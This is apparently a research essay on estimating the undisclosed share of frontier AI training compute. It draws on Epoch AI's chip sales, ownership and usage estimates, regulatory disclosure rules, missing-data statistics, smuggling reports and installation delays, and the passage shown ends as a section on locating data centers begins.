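# Estimating the hidden share of frontier AI compute from incomplete disclosures

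## What is reported about AI compute and what is missing

AI compute means the specialized chips used for artificial intelligence and the arithmetic they perform. Frontier AI compute is the part used for the most capable models, which come from a small group of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies publish little about how much compute they use, so researchers estimate the rest from chip sales, satellite images, company accounts and the performance of the finished models. Statisticians face a similar problem when they estimate numbers of wild animals or war deaths from incomplete lists, and some of their methods may apply here.

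At the end of 2026, no developer of a leading model has published how much computation went into training it. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found no company-reported figure for any model on a timeline of leading models. Almost all of those from the past year lack even a rough outside estimate. In the broader set of notable models, half have no estimate of any kind. Most existing estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, 2026), written for the data site Our World in Data, puts the possible error in those estimates at a factor of 30 or more.

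They want the number because it would help show how much of AI's progress comes from companies using more computation on each model and how much comes from researchers finding better methods of design and training. If most of it comes from computation, then chip factories, power plants and grid connections limit the pace, and these take years to build. If most of it comes from better methods, there is much less to slow it down. Nobody outside the companies can work out the shares without training figures. Ritchie adds that other kinds of disclosure need new reporting systems, whereas developers already have this number and could publish it the same day.

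There is little sign that AI developers will disclose their compute unprompted. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, lists training compute among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may be due to changes in the index, which added new indicators in 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

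### Four quantities and their units

People use "compute" for at least four different things. The world stock is every AI chip in service. Owned capacity is the part of that stock that belongs to one company. Used capacity is what a company can run its own work on, and much of it may belong to someone else, because AI developers often rent. These three describe the size of a pool of machines on a given day. The fourth, training compute, is the total arithmetic that went into one model, added up over weeks or months.

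Who owns AI chips is a poor guide to how much compute each frontier developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. It counts the compute each one uses for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). OpenAI's use is easier to estimate because the company disclosed the total electric power of its data centers, which Epoch AI could convert into a number of chips. Google DeepMind's and Meta's are harder to estimate because outsiders cannot see how the parent companies, which together own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, divide their chips between the lab and the rest of the business.

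A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is an amount of work, measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Readers often confuse the two, partly because some writers use "FLOPS" for the speed and "FLOPs" for the plural. To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance. One H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format common in training.

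Converting machines into work takes a multiplication:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the group's account of its methods, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs. A run on 30,000 H100s for 45 days (about 3.9 million seconds) at 40 percent utilization would use roughly 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The total would be 3.5 × 10^25 at 30 percent and 5.8 × 10^25 at 50 percent. An outsider can therefore estimate a run's compute quite closely if the developer discloses the chips and the dates.

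Capacity alone is a much poorer guide to a model's training compute. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100e. At 40 percent utilization, that many chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in under two days if they all worked on a single model. But developers also use their chips for experiments, abandoned runs and customers' queries, and they do not disclose the split.

### How outsiders estimate a training run

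Where chip details are missing, Epoch AI can sometimes count the operations instead. For a standard dense language model, one in which every parameter takes part in every step, the rule of thumb is

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter to process each token, plus about four more to correct the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters trained once on 15 trillion tokens would need 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the inputs, since it avoids guessing at utilization. For some newer designs, which activate only part of the model for each token, the count should include only the active parameters.

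For a closed frontier model, both sets of inputs are usually secret. One fallback is to estimate training compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes models with known training compute, fits a curve to their scores on each benchmark, and reads off the amount of compute that would match the unknown model's scores. This method assumes that the unknown model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the known ones, so its estimates can't help answer Bachler and colleagues' question of how much progress comes from compute and how much from better methods. Epoch AI advises researchers to leave such estimates out of any analysis of benchmark scores against compute.

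Each entry gets a confidence grade. Our World in Data's training compute page, *Notable AI models*, lists the three grades with their 90 percent intervals: a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP therefore covers about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, a range that includes both of the main legal thresholds for frontier models. Epoch AI's example of a speculative entry is OpenAI's GPT-4, whose estimate relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and the length of the run.

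Better hardware disclosure would narrow these ranges, but even developers who give their models away disclose their hardware inconsistently. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, searched the model pages, code and papers behind the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They found no sign of the training chips for more than 40 percent of the models. The search may have missed some disclosures, because it relied on software to spot chip names and related code. Epoch AI's database lists training hardware for 38 percent of the closed models in its notable set, and the share reported by developers themselves must be lower. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses which chips it used to train each model.

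### Hidden from whom

A missing figure can be hidden in three senses. It may be unknown to the public, unreported to a regulator, or concealed, meaning that someone is taking steps to keep an observer from finding out.

Most of the gaps in the Our World in Data chart may only be gaps in public knowledge. Ritchie notes that developers have to track training compute for regulatory purposes, and that a handful of regulators may know more than the public does. A figure can also lawfully go unreported to regulators if the training run falls below a reporting threshold or the chips belong to a cloud company that no rule covers. A developer that ignored a duty to report would leave the same gap.

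When a developer leaves something out of its disclosures, that is only weak evidence that it is hiding it on purpose. Ríos and colleagues mention that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has not disclosed any use of Huawei chips in its model documents, although press reports widely describe such use. The omission could be deliberate or just a documentation habit, and some Chinese developers announce such things only in Chinese. Smuggled chips are a clearer case of concealment, since the buyer has a strong reason not to list them. For an inspector, checking a number that a company has filed is a different task from discovering a training run that nobody filed. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a publication of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, therefore covers the verification of both declared and undeclared training runs.

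A hidden share is the fraction of a total that a particular observer cannot see, so both the total and the observer must be stated. For one company's training compute in a given year, the hidden share might be all of it for a newspaper reader, half for a regulator and none for the company's own finance department.

### Who must report what

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who or what it covers | Compute information for authorities | Compute information for the public |
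|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification | In force, enforceable since August 2026 | General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Proof that the model meets the threshold | A list of models, no figures required |
| EU AI Act, documentation | In force, enforceable since August 2026 | General-purpose models, with an exemption for some open-source ones | Training compute, on request | None required |
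| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | No figure required | No figure required |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | No figure required | No figure required |
| US federal reporting order | Revoked January 2025 | Models above 10^26 FLOP and very large clusters | None now | None |
| Financial filings | Depends on the stock exchange | Listed companies | Spending, in money | The same |
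| EU data-center reporting | In force | Sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Power, energy and water use | Totals only |

The European Union requires the most disclosure. Its AI Act classifies models by training compute. European Commission guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm, and imposes further duties on its provider. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it, and to include the information needed to demonstrate this. This wording may allow a company to prove that it crossed the threshold without disclosing a precise total.

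The same article lets the Commission designate a model that nobody notified, if it becomes aware of one. Outside estimates have an official use here because they can alert the Commission to such a model, but they can currently be wrong by a factor of 10 or 30, which would make a designation based on them hard to defend if the company challenged it. The Commission could also learn of a model from people who work with AI providers. It has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool through which these people can report suspected violations.

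Providers must keep technical documentation that contains a fuller figure. The relevant annex, in a copy hosted by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists the computational resources used in training (for example in FLOP), the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice can enter the required information in a standard form. Under the code's *Transparency Chapter*, which the institute also reproduces, the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these models) receives entries meant for it only when it asks. It must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and it may ask only for what is strictly necessary to its task. Everyone who receives the information must keep it confidential. Signatories are "encouraged to consider" publishing the information but are not required to do so.

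As a result, the one legal regime here that clearly covers a model's training compute keeps the figure private. The Act does require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A model's presence on the list would suggest that its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, but not how much more. Even that inference could be wrong, because the Commission may also designate models on other grounds.

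California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Alston Privacy, uses training compute to decide which developers it covers but does not require them to publish a compute figure. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, lists what a developer must publish with a new frontier model: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The incident and risk reports that go to the state are exempt from California's public records law, and their required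 contents do not include a compute figure either.

The drafters recognized that a threshold nobody can check is a problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, considering among other things whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered. A FLOP threshold is hard for outsiders to verify as long as developers keep the number of chips and the length of the training run secret.

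New York's RAISE Act has closely followed the California text since it was amended on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same 10^26 threshold and requires the same items in the public report. It also requires large frontier developers to register with the state. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that the portal opened in November, ahead of the deadline of 1 January 2027, when the amended law takes effect. According to a law firm's summary, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), registration covers business names, addresses, certain owners and contact points. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. This would help somewhat in estimating how many developers fall under the threshold rule, but the list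 would contain no FLOP or chip figures. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) adds that the state's attorney general has set up a team to enforce the law. Illinois has its own law, SB 315, which starts in 2027.

The United States briefly had a broader federal rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models above 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered anyone who possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly 100,000 H100e on the conversion above. The cluster requirement is the more relevant one for estimating total compute because, unlike the European and state rules, it applied to hardware rather than models. It would have covered a company that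 had bought the chips but not yet trained a large model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. DWT describes a later executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI rules they consider too burdensome.

Financial filings are unusually valuable because they are public, but they give amounts in money rather than compute. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, their listing documents disclosed what they had spent on compute for research and development. Epoch AI compared this total with the cost of the final training runs. The figures covered different periods, from the last quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 for MiniMax and from the second half of 2024 to the first half of 2025 for Z.ai. Epoch AI matched the spending to models released one quarter later. Converting such spending to FLOP also requires assuming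 a price per hour of chip time. Larger companies' accounts are harder to use because one line for servers or cloud services can cover much besides AI.

Under the EU's reporting scheme, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report each site's energy and water use to a European database every year. Only the totals for countries and for the EU are public, and many operators did not file in the first round. Figures for individual sites are confidential. Electric power can serve as a rough measure of chip capacity, as it did for OpenAI, but a national total is much less useful because it combines AI chips with ordinary web servers and bank computers.

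### Empty cells and absent rows

These rules and databases leave two kinds of gap. A listed model may have no figure for its training compute, or a model may not be listed at all. Epoch AI tracks more than 3,700 models and calls a model notable if it advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations, had over a million monthly users, was historically significant or cost more than a million dollars to train. A model that its developer uses only internally and never mentions can hardly be included. Estimating the missing compute figures does not identify the missing models, so the two problems need different methods.

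Statisticians describe why a value is missing from a dataset in terms that go back to Donald Rubin's work in 1976. Here, Y is a model's training compute, X is everything else an outsider can observe about the model (the company, the release date, whether the weights are open), and R = 1 if the compute figure is public.

- Values are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap is the same for every model: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1).
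- Values are missing at random, a confusing name, if the chance of a gap depends only on what outsiders can observe: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X).
- Values are missing not at random if the chance of a gap still depends on the value itself, even among models that look alike in every observed respect: P(R = 1 | X, Y) varies with Y.

Suppose there are 200 models. A hundred are open and took 10^24 FLOP each to train. The other hundred are closed, and 50 of them took 10^25.5 FLOP each while 50 took 10^26.5. The average exponent is 25. If a computer fault deletes half the figures at random, the remaining exponents will still average about 25, and the estimate will only be less precise.

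Now suppose that 80 of the open models and 20 of the closed ones have published figures, and that the 20 are a random sample of the closed group. The published average is 24.4, which is too low by a factor of four. An analyst who knows that half of all models are closed can correct this by giving the closed group half the weight, which brings the average back to 25.

But suppose the 20 published closed models all come from the smaller half, because developers don't disclose their largest runs. The same reweighting then gives 24.75, which is too low by a factor of about 1.8. The published figures would not reveal the error, because an analyst would also see twenty closed models at 10^25.5 if every closed model were that size.

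The figures are not missing completely at random, since Ritchie finds that the missing models are mostly frontier ones. It is harder to tell which of the other two descriptions fits. Frontier models are recent and come from a few companies. If those companies withhold every figure as a matter of policy, then knowing which company trained a model may be enough to explain why its compute figure is missing, regardless of how large that figure is. Reweighting would still fail, because a company that publishes nothing leaves no figures to weight up. If companies instead decide run by run, and withhold a figure because it is embarrassingly large or small, then the gaps depend on the values, and no one could measure how strongly without the withheld figures.

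## Counting chips from sales and treating the rest as a residual

A developer that publishes nothing about its compute still uses chips that somebody made and sold, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of ways to enforce an international AI agreement, lists the bottlenecks in the supply chain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and one firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest.

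This concentration is the best reason to start with the sellers. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (which produces Google's chips) report their revenue every quarter, so an analyst can estimate the world total, including chips in secret data centers, without disclosures from the users. Epoch AI also checks its chip counts against the supply of wafers, packaging and memory, since an estimate that requires more memory than suppliers produced must be wrong.

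Epoch AI has built three linked datasets this way. Chip Sales estimates how many chips each company sold, and Chip Owners estimates who bought them. The Chip Users figures for the five frontier developers build on both, and each step adds assumptions.

### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, the calculation for each type of chip is

chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × that chip's share of revenue ÷ average price

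Nvidia reports its compute revenue, which was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year, $102.3 billion the year after that, and $111 billion in the following nine months. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of this came from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales by chip, so Epoch AI infers the split from what executives tell investors. It takes chip prices from press reports and analysts.

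The H20, for example, is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. It brought in about 13 percent of Nvidia's compute revenue in the year to January 2025, or roughly $13 billion. At Epoch AI's mid-range price of $12,200, that revenue corresponds to a little over a million chips. Analysts cited by Reuters also estimated about a million for 2024.

A better test came in late 2025, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave totals for sales outside China up to October. Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. (Huang said 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its combined count is about 2 percent too low, but it undercounts Blackwells, each equivalent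 to about 2.5 H100e, so its compute total is 7 or 8 percent too low.

The Hopper half of that test is also weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI's estimate is not entirely independent of Huang's count. Huang said the 4 million chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's reading of Nvidia's accounts suggests about $126 billion, which would mean a price closer to $30,000. Epoch AI then raised its price range for Hoppers, partly to fit Huang's count.

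Other sellers disclose less. Google does not publish how many of its TPUs (tensor processing units, its own AI chips) it buys, so Epoch AI divides Broadcom's AI revenue by a chip price estimated from the cost of the parts and an assumed profit margin. It relies mainly on one count that Amazon disclosed for Trainium chips, and on outside analysts for Huawei's chips. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Trainium figures.

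Even when revenue is well known, a wrong guess about which chip versions were selling can distort the compute estimate. When Epoch AI revised its TPU model, estimated spending rose by less than 3 percent and the number of chips by about 5 percent. Estimated compute rose by 36 percent, because in the new model Google switched to more powerful versions sooner.

### From chips to owners

Nvidia names groups of customers but rarely discloses how much any single customer buys. The biggest group is the hyperscalers, the giant cloud and internet companies Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle. Nvidia doesn't usually break out their individual purchases, so Epoch AI has to combine its statements about the group with analysts' estimates for each company and the companies' own capital spending.

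Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta at 9.3, Amazon at 7.5 and Google at 5.6. Epoch AI averages these with figures from the research firm Omdia. It then divides the averages by 0.88, because data-center products made up about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and the four companies presumably buy few gaming chips.

The resulting shares don't quite fit Nvidia's 2025 statement that "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI takes this phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, but not Meta. The analysts' shares for Microsoft, Amazon and Google add up to 37 percent. Oracle would have needed 13 percent to fill the gap, far more than its spending suggests, so Epoch AI raised the shares of Amazon and Google as well.

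Meta's capital spending indicates that it bought more than 11 percent of Nvidia's output in 2025. If its share had stayed at 11 percent, the fraction of its capital budget going to Nvidia would have fallen that year, which is unlikely for a company rapidly expanding its AI work.

| Buyer | Share of Nvidia's data-center revenue, 2024 | Share used for 2025 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
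| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | None needed |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% | Growth in capital spending |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% | Nvidia's statements on cloud providers |
| Google | 8% | about 9% | Nvidia's statements on cloud providers |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% | Capital spending roughly tripled |

The rounded 2025 shares for the four cloud providers still add up to only 46 or 47 percent, a little short of Nvidia's half.

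Big buyers get discounts, so their share of revenue also slightly understates their share of chips. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, they get (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d) times as many chips per dollar as the average price implies. If h is one half and d is between 5 and 10 percent, they get 3 to 6 percent more chips.

Some owners disclose enough that these steps aren't needed. CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips), reported adding 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip. For 2025 it reported only power. To convert that power into chips, Epoch AI used the 2024 ratio for Hoppers and server specifications for Blackwells. It estimated that CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100e running by the end of the year. At typical rental prices, that fleet would have earned about $4.9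 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainiums to Amazon, at least through 2025. This may become inaccurate for TPUs, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of them from Broadcom.

### From owners to users

OpenAI rents nearly all of its chips, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips it uses from the data-center power the company disclosed: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the conversion.

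Epoch AI gives 90 percent odds that the gigawatts cover only the computing equipment, not cooling and other building overheads. It assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold about one quarter earlier. It then divides the capacity by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network. That is about 1,450 watts for an H100 and 2,090 watts for a Blackwell chip, which is equal to 2.53 H100e. A megawatt therefore provides about 690 H100e with H100s and about 1,210 with Blackwells.

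| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated compute | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | about 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | about 640 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million H100e | about 920 |

OpenAI's power grew 9.5 times in two years, while its estimated compute grew about 17 times. The difference comes from Epoch AI's assumption about which chips filled the new capacity. With 1.9 gigawatts, OpenAI would have had about 1.3 million H100e if all its chips were Hoppers and about 2.3 million if they were all Blackwells. The 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million covers most of that range. If the disclosed power included cooling after all, the estimate would be just over 1 million.

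A second estimate of OpenAI's compute comes from its reported cloud bills. The $16.3 billion it spent in 2025 converts to 1.64 million H100e at the end of that year, close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 H100e and power gives 384,000.

The other developers' figures need more guesswork. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million H100e for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned and estimates that 69 percent of them were up and running. It then has to guess the lab's share. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI supposes that DeepMind's work took 35 percent of that half and 57 percent of the other, or 46 percent overall:

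4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

Only the even split between the cloud business and everything else comes from Google. The 90 percent interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e, roughly 30 percent of all AI compute sold by then. Most of the other 70 percent also has a known owner, and much of it is used for tasks such as ranking advertisements, recommending videos and serving cloud customers. Chips can change users quickly without changing owners. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with about 280,000 H100e that SpaceX's own AI lab had been using.

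### World totals and growth

*Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reported a world total of over 15 million H100e in January 2026, drawing more than 10 gigawatts. Later versions of the data give higher totals. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives 21.3 million for the end of 2025, up from about 2.5 million in early 2024. The January figure was probably lower because Nvidia's published accounts then ran only to October 2025.

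Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of this compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter, a measure of new capacity, has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly 6 times a year. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Google's supply is still rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100e, double the compute of the quarter before.

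The other rate is for the total stock, which grew about 3.3 times a year from 2022 and 2.6 times in the latest year measured. If the latest rate has held, the stock will have grown from about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to more than 50 million by the end of 2026. Measuring the stock in H100e may understate how much more useful it has become, because the unit compares only peak arithmetic speed. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw compute, which grew 2.6 times.

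### The residual

A residual is what remains of an estimated total after subtracting everything traced to known owners. Using Epoch AI's ownership data, Koopmanschap and Barten start from a world total of 20.2 million and trace 15.7 million to named companies:

20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million

Of the remainder, 1.12 million is assigned to China and 3.36 million to other owners. Together these make up a residual of 22 percent, which leaves coverage at 78 percent. The residual falls to 17 percent if it excludes the Chinese part, for which the country is known but the companies are not.

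These units must be H100 equivalents (H100e), although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI assigns all H20s to China. Nvidia sold about a million in 2024, and its $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the spring of 2025 would add another 400,000 at Epoch AI's price. Those 1.4 million physical chips already exceed the 1.12 million given for all of China, and that figure should also include Huawei's output. The conflict disappears if the figure is in H100e, because an H20 has only a fraction of an H100's speed. The unit matters to anyone looking for the missing chips, because a million H100e could be just 400,000 Blackwells.

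Small percentage errors in two large numbers can make a big difference to the gap between them. Suppose the total and the traced amount each had an independent standard error of 10 percent, or 2.02 million and 1.57 million. The standard error of the residual would be

√(2.02² + 1.57²) ≈ 2.6 million

A 95 percent interval would then run from about −0.5 million to 9.5 million, so the data could not rule out a residual of zero.

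But the errors are not independent, because Epoch AI works out most owners' holdings as shares of the same sales estimate. If it has overestimated all sales by 10 percent, the total and the traced amount are both 10 percent too high, and so is the residual, which is then off by only 0.45 million. In general, with a correlation of ρ between the two errors, the standard error is

√(2.02² + 1.57² − 2ρ × 2.02 × 1.57)

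which falls to about 0.9 million when ρ is 0.9. Some mistakes cancel out completely. Epoch AI credits every TPU to Google, so a 36 percent revision to TPU compute moves the total and the traced amount by the same quantity and leaves the residual where it was.

The accuracy of the residual depends more on knowing who bought Nvidia's chips than on knowing how many it sold, because any error in the hyperscalers' share passes directly into the residual. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025 and that the hyperscalers owned about 60 percent of them. If their true share was 55 percent, about 650,000 more H100e belong in the residual. Nvidia's own wording, such as "approximately 50%" and "slightly over 50%", leaves room for an error of a few points.

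Epoch AI expects that much of the 3.36 million H100e in its "other" category belongs to neoclouds such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, whose names are public even though most of their chip counts aren't. The category also includes companies that buy chips for their own use, national laboratories, and projects supported by governments outside the United States. Tesla is included too, even though it has told investors that it has 120,000 H100e for training, because Epoch AI groups some small owners there to keep its charts simple.

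Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The million is a judgment, and nobody has published the owner-by-owner count that would support it. The bound also applies only to chips whose owner is unknown. A company could train an undisclosed model on chips it is known to own without changing the residual. Even when the owner is known, the building that houses the chips may not be. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* inventory covers an estimated 44 percent of the world's compute.

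### Smuggled chips

Some of the residual was smuggled into China. Epoch AI cites a 2025 estimate by Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security, that smugglers brought in more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s in 2024, and notes that the figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's own newer estimate is between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e over 2024 and 2025. The two estimates are hard to compare because they cover different periods and the first counts chips rather than compute. Epoch AI's median estimate of what Chinese customers have legally bought from Nvidia since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, so they may well have obtained more through smuggling.

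These smuggled chips are not part of the 1.12 million in Koopmanschap and Barten's Chinese category, which includes only official sales. They are still in the world total, because Nvidia sold them. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's largest customers did not divert any, and that most passed through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia. If so, nearly all of them should be among the 3.36 million H100e of "other" owners, where they would make up 9 to 48 percent. If a large customer did resell chips, some of the smuggled compute would be in the traced 15.7 million and the residual would be too small.

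Individual cases account for only part of the range. In 2026 US prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro over shipments of Nvidia servers worth at least $500 million and possibly $2.5 billion. At about $40,000 per chip, that is 12,500 to 62,500 chips. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered. Without a registry that tracks each chip from the factory, such discrepancies are among the few direct signs that chips have been diverted.

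None of these figures include compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, which was legal under US rules as of early 2026. The ownership data lists those chips under the cloud company's name.

### Chips that are sold but not running

Adding up sales can overstate the compute in use, because old chips wear out and new ones take time to install. Retirement has made little difference so far. Epoch AI thinks a chip probably lasts three to six years. When the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, chips sold more than three years ago make up less than 3 percent of the total, though retirement will matter more if sales growth slows. Demand for older chips has also stayed strong enough that Epoch AI assumes CoreWeave will retire none in 2026.

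Installation delays matter much more. Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, puts the value of the chips sitting in warehouses at over $200 billion. If that is right, a large part of the world's AI compute has been sold but is not yet running. Epoch AI assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between the sale of a chip and its first use. Because the stock is growing rapidly, even a short delay means that many of the chips sold are not yet in use. At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, 86 percent of the chips sold are running if the delay is half a quarter, 74 percent if it is one quarter, and 55 percent if it is two. If 74 percent held for the whole world, about 5 million of the 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were not yet in use, which is more than the entire residual.

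Zitron's figure may not be far outside that range. Nvidia's sales were about $70 billion a quarter at the end of 2025, with data-center revenue up 75 percent on the year before. If sales kept growing at that rate, they reached a little over $100 billion a quarter by the autumn of 2026. The warehouses would then hold about two quarters' worth of sales, which matches the long end of Epoch AI's assumption. A stockpile that large would be a serious problem for an estimate of how much compute is running, but much less of one for an estimate of how much exists, because stored chips still have owners who can install them later.

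Epoch AI concedes that detailed evidence on these delays is lacking. CoreWeave once told investors that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it was deploying tens of thousands of Blackwells within weeks of getting access to a finished building. But in early 2025, overheating racks held up many already delivered Blackwell systems for months. Epoch AI also argues that buyers would not keep paying for chips they could not install, so strong sales now suggest there was no severe backlog earlier. This argument is reasonable for a backlog lasting years, but it provides little evidence about the last few quarters, when buyers may have been stocking up for fear of a shortage.

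Construction data gives some reason to think the stored chips will be installed. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data centers in advanced construction and due in 2027, and suggest that the shortage could shift from buildings to chips. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind this forecast. A count of buildings due next year also doesn't show how many chips were in storage this September. A delay in installing chips would affect some estimates more than others. Epoch AI bases its figure for OpenAI on data-center power, which should largely leave out chips in storage. It bases its figures for Google DeepMind and Meta on purchases, so those would be too high if the true delay were longer than one quarter.

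## Finding data centers and measuring how many were missed

Counting data centers largely avoids the problem of chips in storage and depends less on what companies disclose. An owner can keep its chip orders secret, but it still has to connect the building to power, apply for local permits and usually install cooling equipment outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) argues that large sites are discoverable mainly because their chillers are hard to hide.

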